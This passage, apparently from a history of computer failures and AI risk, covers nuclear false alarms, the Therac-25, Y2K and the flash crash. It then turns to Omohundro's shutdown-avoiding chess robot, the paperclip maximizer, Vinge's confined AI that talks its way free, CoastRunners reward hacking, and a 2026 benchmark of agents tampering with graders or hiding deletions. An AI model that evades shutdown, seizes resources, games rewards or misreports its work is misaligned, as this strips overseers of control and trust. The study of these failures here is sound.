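| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines, and later 2,020 from land | A chip had failed |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet Union) | Five American land-based missiles | Satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds |

Only the alert of June 1980 came from a broken part. The Greenland radar had detected a real object, the moon, but nobody had thought to specify how the system should respond to it. This was a specification failure, like that of Wiener's bottle factory.

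Borning explained that a mathematical proof of a program's correctness shows only that the program matches its specification, so the 1960 system might have passed. He called writing the specification the "hardest and most intractable problem" in building such software. Ordinary use soon exposes a mistake about the moon, because the moon rises regularly, but it cannot expose a mistake that matters only when both countries have their forces on full alert, which had never happened.

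In November 1979, a simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, considers this a distortion. Its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that engineers were testing software on NORAD's computer when the simulated attack somehow got into the regular warning display, and that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused for lack of money.

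Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a report from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions within a minute, and that officers had conclusively judged the attack false within six minutes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's aircraft for commanding a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown admitted errors but was reassured that people could override "computer mistakes".

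The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was less reassured and wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom, the White House military aide who had forwarded Brown's report, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was about to decide whether to place new American missiles in Europe, and the State Department's *TNF* (1979) told diplomats to assure the allies that the safeguards had worked. Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

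The Soviet alarm of 1983 could not have affected public fears at the time, because the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for other evidence instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. In 1987, Borning wrote that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way.

### Who got the 3 a.m. call?

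The best-known story from these years is about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, recounted it in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

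Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false alarm, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated Odom's call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), an Arms Control Association article, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the documents better. The June alert lasted from about 2:25 to 3 a.m. in Washington, and its false missile totals were full of twos. Brzezinski remembered asking Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. SAC's bomber crews started their engines in June, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert in November. A later National Security Archive posting also quotes Odom on the June conference call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

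The story may include memories of another night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke Odom on 3 October 1979 about the supposed missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. In his memo that morning, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom noted that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski into the call and had considered doing so. Gates's sequence of three calls still rests on Brzezinski's memory.

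### How close the false alarms came to war

Borning thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had time to notice that the computers were wrong, and NORAD's procedures required confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor. A satellite and a radar were very unlikely to show the same false attack at once. Hart and Goldwater agreed, and argued that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the computers' errors. Officers had plenty of practice, since in 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America.

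Borning still worried about what would happen in a crisis. Officers who expected an attack would be slower to suspect a computer error. Each side might also see the other's precautions and respond with its own, as the European powers did when they mobilised in 1914. An assistant secretary of defense said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked whether a false alarm could set off such an escalation.

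Coincidences could make matters worse. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack. No computer caused this scare, but Borning expected faster and more closely linked warning systems to make such false patterns more dangerous.

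Podvig trusts human judgement less than Brown does. He points out that officers in June 1980 could see sensor data showing no attack and still took a screen of senseless numbers seriously. On 6 June, when officers already knew the system was producing errors, SAC sounded the alarm again and took 13 minutes to stand down after the other command posts had ended their conference. People were a safeguard in these cases, but they followed checklists written on the assumption that an attack could come at any moment.

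### Launch-on-warning and the computer professionals

The danger of a false alarm depended on how a country planned to respond to a warning. Under a policy of launch-on-warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to wait until an attack has certainly happened and then strike back with the surviving weapons. Launch-on-warning became more attractive as missiles grew accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their underground silos, because an attacker gains little by hitting silos that are already empty.

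The physicist Richard Garwin argued for a limited version in which the United States would fire about 50 missiles, possibly unarmed until they received a coded command in flight. He calculated that stray electrical signals would almost never match the code, and that even with 1,000 such signals a minute, accidental launches would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it was misleading because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on satellites alone, without the radars that provided a second check. The Soviet Union might also detect the missiles and fire back before learning whether they were armed.

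Some officials shared these doubts. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Odom wanted to remove the launch-on-warning option from the war plan in 1979 because he considered the warning systems "just not good enough". The veteran official Paul Nitze called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo from after the June 1980 alerts, Odom compared American war plans to those of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted the president to be able to ride out an attack and respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

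The US government kept the option of launching its missiles on warning of an attack and was deliberately vague about it. President Ronald Reagan stated in a directive that the United States did not rely irrevocably on launch-on-warning but should leave Soviet planners uncertain. Supporters saw the uncertainty as a deterrent. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that US forces were in practice "geared for launch on warning".

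In 1981, computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began discussing the danger of accidental nuclear war on an electronic mailing list. The discussions led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in 1983. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had helped build the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew. Members knew from their own work how computers fail, and believed this gave them a duty to warn the public.

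CPSR argued that no one could make such a complex system reliable enough to justify launching missiles on the basis of its warnings. Borning, a CPSR member, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument. He wrote that programmers can't foresee every situation, and that only long use under real conditions reveals what they have missed. He also cited an estimate that between 20 and 50 percent of corrections to a program introduce a new error. Backup computers add further complexity. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software, plus a fifth running a different system. A correction to an earlier timing error had left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when switched on, and this delayed the launch.

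Borning acknowledged that these arguments did not show that a disaster was likely. He sought only to raise considerable doubt, and held that a system that could help start a nuclear war had to meet a higher standard than any other. Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, sued, arguing that launch-on-warning took away Congress's power to declare war and left the president no time to decide. The courts dismissed the case without ruling on how reliable the computers were.

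### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system of sensors and weapons that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Two years later, David Parnas, a leading software engineer and longtime consultant on military projects, joined a Pentagon panel on the computing the system would need. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned within weeks and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

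Parnas began by explaining why engineers can trust a bridge. A slightly heavier load bends it slightly more, so a few tests show how it will behave under the loads in between. Software lacks this continuity, because one wrong symbol can change everything a program does. A large program also has far too many possible states for anyone to test every one. Programmers therefore make software dependable by using it and correcting the errors they find.

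The programmers of a missile shield could not know in advance what missiles and decoys the enemy would use or which parts of the system the enemy would destroy. They could not rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before they could correct any errors. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for relying on the shield, though he did not claim to have proved that it would fail. Because the United States could not rely on the shield, it would keep its missiles, and the Soviet Union, which could not count on the shield failing, would build more.

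CPSR helped to sponsor a public debate on the question at MIT that October. Parnas's opponents included members of the panel he had left. In December the panel reported that the software was feasible if the Pentagon designed the shield as a loose network whose parts could fight independently. Engineers could then test each part separately, and one error would not bring down the whole network. This design dealt well with the software's size but less well with surprises, because every part might meet the same unforeseen decoy.

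### *WarGames* and the intruder

The film *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, exactly three years after the chip failed. In the film, many missile officers refuse to launch during a drill, so the government gives their job to a computer that constantly plays simulated wars. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer, guesses a password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show a Soviet missile attack. The officers discover that the attack is simulated, but the computer keeps playing and searches for the launch codes it needs to win. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

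The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* credits that day's false alarm with inspiring *WarGames*, although it misdates the film to 1980. The resemblance is obvious, but the computer in the film is trying to win the game its makers gave it, not malfunctioning. Wiener had feared almost exactly this from a machine trained on war games. The story is not really about misuse either, because the boy means no harm.

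Reagan saw the film at Camp David that weekend. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan retold the plot a few days later at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

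The "problem" Vessey referred to was that outsiders could get into military computers. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which warned that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could intercept government communications and break into government computers. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting both. Members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency overseeing civilian systems, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for most of them.

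The directive thus addressed the threat of a boy breaking in by modem, but not a machine that pursues the wrong objective, the decision to take people out of the launch process, or launch-on-warning. Kaplan's account suggests one reason, which is that officials could turn to computer security specialists who already had a remedy for break-ins. Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about the security of networked computers since 1967. When the screenwriters asked him, while writing the film, whether an outsider could really get into a NORAD computer, he told them that it was possible.

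In the summer of 1983, the public learned that teenagers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after their telephone area code, had entered unclassified military networks. Gizmodo credits *WarGames* with inspiring them. A congressional report on the first federal computer crime law, passed in 1984, cited the film as a realistic picture of what someone could reach with a home computer. The false alarm that most closely resembled the film, in November 1979, involved no intruder. Afterwards, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers would no longer run simulated attacks on the computer used to detect real ones.

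*The Terminator* was released in October 1984, a month after the directive. In it, the American military connects a defence computer called Skynet to everything and trusts it to run the whole system. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Its motive seems to be self-protection, but viewers might well have remembered it as hatred because the film shows one of its machines hunting a woman.

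The computer in *WarGames* learns that it is wrong with help from its creator, whereas Skynet in *The Terminator* takes only a microsecond to decide to exterminate humanity, leaving no time for anyone to teach it. The films came out 16 months apart and gave their computers much the same military job, so filmgoers could come away fearing both misguided and murderous machines. Officials could respond to *WarGames* by keeping strangers out of their computers, but better passwords, new chips or a few more minutes of warning would not have stopped Skynet.

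## Software failures and superintelligence as separate subjects, 1984 to 2012

In 1984, the year of *The Terminator*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, a book about nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other systems in which small faults can grow into disasters. He became a central figure for the engineers and social scientists who investigated accidents, including some that involved computers. Over the next three decades, a much smaller group of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers wrote about superintelligence, which was still hypothetical, and the two groups seldom cited each other.

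### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

Perrow's starting point was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a pump failure, a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each failure was minor, but together they left the operators unable to understand what was happening in the plant.

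Perrow thought that two properties made a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* describes as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. An encyclopedia entry, *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of two failures that start a fire and also silence the fire alarm. Someone who then sets off the alarm by hand may help the fire spread if the alarm also opens doors.

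Perrow argued that a serious accident is bound to happen eventually in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if rare, just as death is normal though each person dies only once. He doubted that more safety devices would help, because they add parts that can interact. He also thought such systems made contradictory demands on managers, who must leave people on the spot free to improvise because the system is complex, but also have everyone follow central orders immediately because it is tightly coupled.

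A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations manage both. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can stop a landing. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), these "high-reliability organisations" all put safety first, train constantly and build in backups. Leaders can safely leave decisions to the people closest to the danger because everyone shares the same goals.

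These organisations' good record does not refute Perrow, because a rare accident may not have happened yet. Perrow also thought that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so it was a poor counterexample. But his claim is hard to test, and it matters little to a manager if the accident is likely to come only after the plant has closed. Williams and Yampolskiy write that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change. After years without trouble, staff drift from written procedures to quicker ways of working, and they can no longer coordinate closely when an emergency requires it.

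### The Therac-25

The best-documented computer accidents of the period happened in cancer clinics. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path.

The older Therac-20 had circuits and mechanical locks that blocked an unsafe beam whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one person had written over several years. AECL installed 11 of the new machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents from lawsuits and government files.

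On 21 March 1986, a man came to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads of electrons to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change the "x" to "e", and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the settings were verified. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed a dose reading that was far too low, along with "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed.

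The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations done after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, but the dose reading had been low because the radiation overwhelmed the detectors.

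AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing, and reportedly told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal dose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared only when they edited the screen quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

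The program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam. Because of a programming error, it checked for the operator's corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator made a correction later in the eight seconds, one part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program never checked whether the two matched.

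A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes, and a patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

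Leveson and Turner warned against blaming these two errors alone, because "there is always another software bug". The Therac-20 contained the same editing error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it, because beginners edited the screen in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima relied on this assurance when a patient developed a striped burn that December, and they recorded the cause as unknown. After the second overdose in Tyler, AECL wrote to clinics telling them to remove the cursor key's cap and tape over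 the switch beneath it. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter did not mention the danger. Eventually the company had to add safeguards that worked independently of the software.

### Y2K and the crash of 6 May 2010

Far more people worried about the "Y2K bug". Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, which was once very expensive, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might treat "00" as 1900. People feared that the errors would spread between connected systems and shut down power stations, banks and air traffic control. According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), the approaching date gave Perrow a good occasion to update his book. American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together at a base in Colorado that New Year, so that neither country would mistake a computer fault for an attack.

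The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 computer problem. Worldwide estimates started at around $300 billion. Very little then went wrong. A ground station for American spy satellites malfunctioned for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and, as a result, their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

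Those who had led the Y2K repairs argued that little went wrong because programmers had found and corrected many real faults. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed to countries and small businesses that had done little and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders answered that the less prepared countries depended less on computers, or used software that American companies had already repaired. The repairs probably did prevent a great many errors in bills and records. But if the fears of general collapse had been sound, at least some unprepared places should have suffered badly.

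Programmers usually chose the two-digit year behind the "Y2K bug" deliberately, and their programs handled it as written. The failure was in the specification rather than the code, and it became dangerous because people kept using the programs for longer than expected.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent. US market regulators traced much of the fall to an investment firm that was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its program to target 9 percent of the trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster.

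Even if every program in this account worked as designed, the crash fits Perrow's description of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. The regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. Their account of the crash remains disputed, partly because American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it through misuse, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

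### Superintelligence as a mistake by its makers

Lukeprog's timeline of ideas about dangerous AI, which goes up to 1993, cites none of this work on accidents. Leveson and Turner cited physicists, regulators and software engineers, but nobody who wrote about superintelligence. Two bibliographies are a small sample, but in 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy were still presenting accident theory and AI safety as two fields to bring together.

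In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored conference that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the "singularity", and drew on Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Vinge did not expect people to be able to keep such a machine confined. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoners would feel like about half a minute to the jailers, and over several years the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

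Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience in April 2000 with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because all three might copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could cause unlimited harm. He proposed that people give up some lines of research. Joy was one of the few to connect the two subjects. He wrote that his career-long struggle to make software reliable had made him doubt that people could design such a future safely.

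The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated superintelligence as one danger among many in *Existential Risks* (2002), which ranked the ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out, roughly by how likely he thought them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of microscopic machines, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. He described people causing the superintelligence disaster by mistake. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who had asked.

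Bostrom also gave a reason for setting aside the study of ordinary accidents. He argued that societies had learned to handle disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl by trial and error, but that nobody would be left to learn from extinction. This is a good argument against waiting for the first catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ignore smaller accidents. The Therac-25 investigation exposed habits, such as trusting a safety estimate that left out the software, and the makers of a far more powerful system could share them.

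Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguished two ways that the builders of an AI could destroy the world by mistake. They could choose the wrong target, which he called a philosophical failure, or they could build a system that does not work as they expected once conditions change, which he called a technical failure. He illustrated technical failure with a story, probably a legend, about an army that trained a program to recognise tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the program learned to recognise cloudy weather. Yudkowsky also warned against inferring a machine's motives from its abilities, since the fact that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city is no reason to think that it would.

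### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro nevertheless thought that some motives were predictable. He made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper he presented in Memphis in March 2008. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, broadly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. He argues that if such a system can alter its own program, it has a strong reason to improve itself, because an improvement will help it for the rest of its existence.

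Self-improvement should also make an AI system's choices more consistent. Omohundro described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. A theorem in economics holds that an agent can avoid such waste only if it acts as though it assigns every outcome a numerical value, or utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A system that looks for its own weaknesses would tend to become such an agent.

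Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will unplug it tonight and it will win none. On average, it can expect 900 wins. If hiding a spare battery would remove that risk but take the time it needs to win five games, it could expect 995 wins, so it hides the battery.

The same reasoning applies to computing power and money, which would help the robot win, and its goal gives it no reason not to steal them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concluded that the robot might break into computers, rob banks, or kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well as chess, because then it would play less chess. Novelists had already imagined something similar. lukeprog cites Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a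 program spreads through computer networks, gathers resources and fakes its own death.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that they would appear unless explicitly counteracted. In the example above, if evading shutdown counted as losing 200 games, the robot would leave the battery alone. But it is hard to foresee every harmful shortcut and give each one the right penalty, as with the vase and the box-moving robot.

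Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that some people who heard the argument stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection. It points out that a chess program searches only through chess moves. Hiding a battery is not a chess move, so the program can never consider it, and anyone who assumes a wider search has already assumed the danger. This is right about chess programs, but it is less reassuring about systems that make plans involving people, money and other computers.

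### Paperclips and single-minded machines

Bostrom described the paperclip-making machine in 2003. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* quotes the passage in which it begins "transforming first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The machine also resists every attempt to divert it, for the reasons Omohundro later explained.

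Readers disagree about how the machine got its goal. Many assume that somebody told it to make paperclips, which would be a specification failure. *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, says the original lesson was that the makers intended some other goal and training left the machine with an arbitrary one. That would be misalignment even though the instructions were sound. Bostrom's text supports the first interpretation better, since he wrote of well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal.

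Either way, the machine's only goal is to make more paperclips, without limit. Real systems need not have a single, limitless goal. People and companies pursue several goals at once and often stop when a result is good enough. The theorem that Omohundro used allows for this, because a consistent agent could value finishing a small task and then waiting for instructions. The theorem also does not show that engineers will build, or training will produce, an agent with one limitless goal. This objection narrows Omohundro's claim from "almost every" powerful system to those that pursue open-ended goals in the wider world. In 2012, no existing machine came close to being such a system, and it was an open question how many future systems would be.

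By then, the two groups meant different things by a computer catastrophe. Perrow and Leveson studied accidents in which the system typically failed to do its job, while Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about hypothetical machines that kill people by doing the wrong job extremely well. The two kinds of catastrophe overlapped, because a program can also cause an accident by faithfully following flawed requirements. Leveson and Turner attributed most computer-related accidents to mistakes or omissions in the requirements, and considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors.

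The larger difference was in what a safeguard could achieve. The fuses in Chicago worked because nothing in the Therac-20 was trying to get past them, whereas Omohundro expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to look for a way around any such barrier.

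## Machine learning revives the fear, 2012 to 2022

Omohundro's chess robot was imaginary, and in 2012 no real machine behaved much like it. But over the next few years, computers began to do things that no programmer had managed to write instructions for, and the old warnings about machine control reached a large new audience.

### Training against a score

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. Programs made five guesses at the category of each photograph, out of 1,000 possible categories. All five of the Toronto program's guesses were wrong for about 15 percent of the photographs, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up.

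The program was a neural network, which turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers, about 60 million in this case. The numbers started out random, and a training program adjusted them automatically. It showed the network labelled photographs, measured how wrong its guesses were, and shifted the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. After many passes through more than a million photographs, the network could recognise things in pictures it had never seen.

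The researchers wrote the training program and decided how to score the guesses, but the network's behaviour came from a search for numbers that scored well. Arthur Samuel had chosen the factors his checkers program weighed, such as pieces gained. A neural network learns its own factors, and its makers usually cannot tell from the numbers what they are.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives points, and adjusts itself so that the actions that earned points become more likely. It has no labelled answers to copy. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used this method to train programs that played classic arcade games about as well as people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) linked the new debate about superintelligence to these results, which it suggested pointed to machines that might learn to maximise their own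 survival without a programmer describing the world to them. That is a large leap from an arcade game, but the programs did find their own strategies from little more than the screen and a score.

Training also changes where a fault can lie. Investigators of the Therac-25 could point to the code that caused the overdoses. A trained system may do the wrong thing even if its code is correct and its training worked perfectly, because the score used in training rewards it.

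The method's most famous success came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then by playing itself. Even experts could not always tell its errors from plans they had not thought of. In the second game, it made a move that some commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. In the fourth, an unexpected move by Lee led it into a series of real mistakes, and it lost.

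### The boat race

Six months after Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported a real case. The company had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

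The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it did not finish the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat following the course hits 20 targets in 100 seconds, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three every 10 seconds, or 30 in the same time. If only targets count, circling is the better strategy, so training would lead the agent to circle, and more training would make it better at circling.

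Google DeepMind (2020) explained the problem as one of "reward shaping", in which designers give an agent points along the way because learning from the final result alone would take too long. These points can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving away, so going in a circle earns nothing.

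OpenAI also suggested having an agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having a person occasionally rate its performance. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But OpenAI pointed out that it might draw the wrong lesson from those games. If most of them penalize driving off the road only slightly, the agent might conclude that driving off the road never matters much.

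The boat race was a specification failure as well as reward hacking. Samuel had thought that a machine either carries out its programmer's intentions or malfunctions, and this agent did neither. The agent had no information about anything outside the game, so its behavior was not evidence of a will to survive or to dominate anyone. The race mattered because it gave other researchers a working counterpart to Wiener's bottle factory to study.

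### Reward hacking in December 2026

Ten years later, developers still have not eliminated reward hacking, and it varies greatly between systems. The security company Gray Swan began publishing test results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often 20 AI models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

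| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the program that graded it, reached a goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

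The test is small, so the gaps between neighbouring models may mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Low scores can also mislead because a tester can count only the cheating it detects. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, which suggests that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

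Unlike the boat, which was never told that it was in a race, these modern agents receive their task in ordinary language and may still take the shortcut.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Much of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* concerns what he called the control problem, which is how people could make sure that a machine far cleverer than they are acts in their interests. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise his two groups of answers. One group limits what the machine can do, for example by isolating it, running it on poor hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. The other tries to give it acceptable goals, either by programming ethical rules directly or by giving it a procedure for working out better ones.

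Bostrom found weaknesses in all the methods he considered for controlling a superintelligent machine. A machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. A machine that works for rewards might not trust people to deliver them. Complete isolation would make a machine safer but useless, and even a narrow channel for communication would carry some risk.

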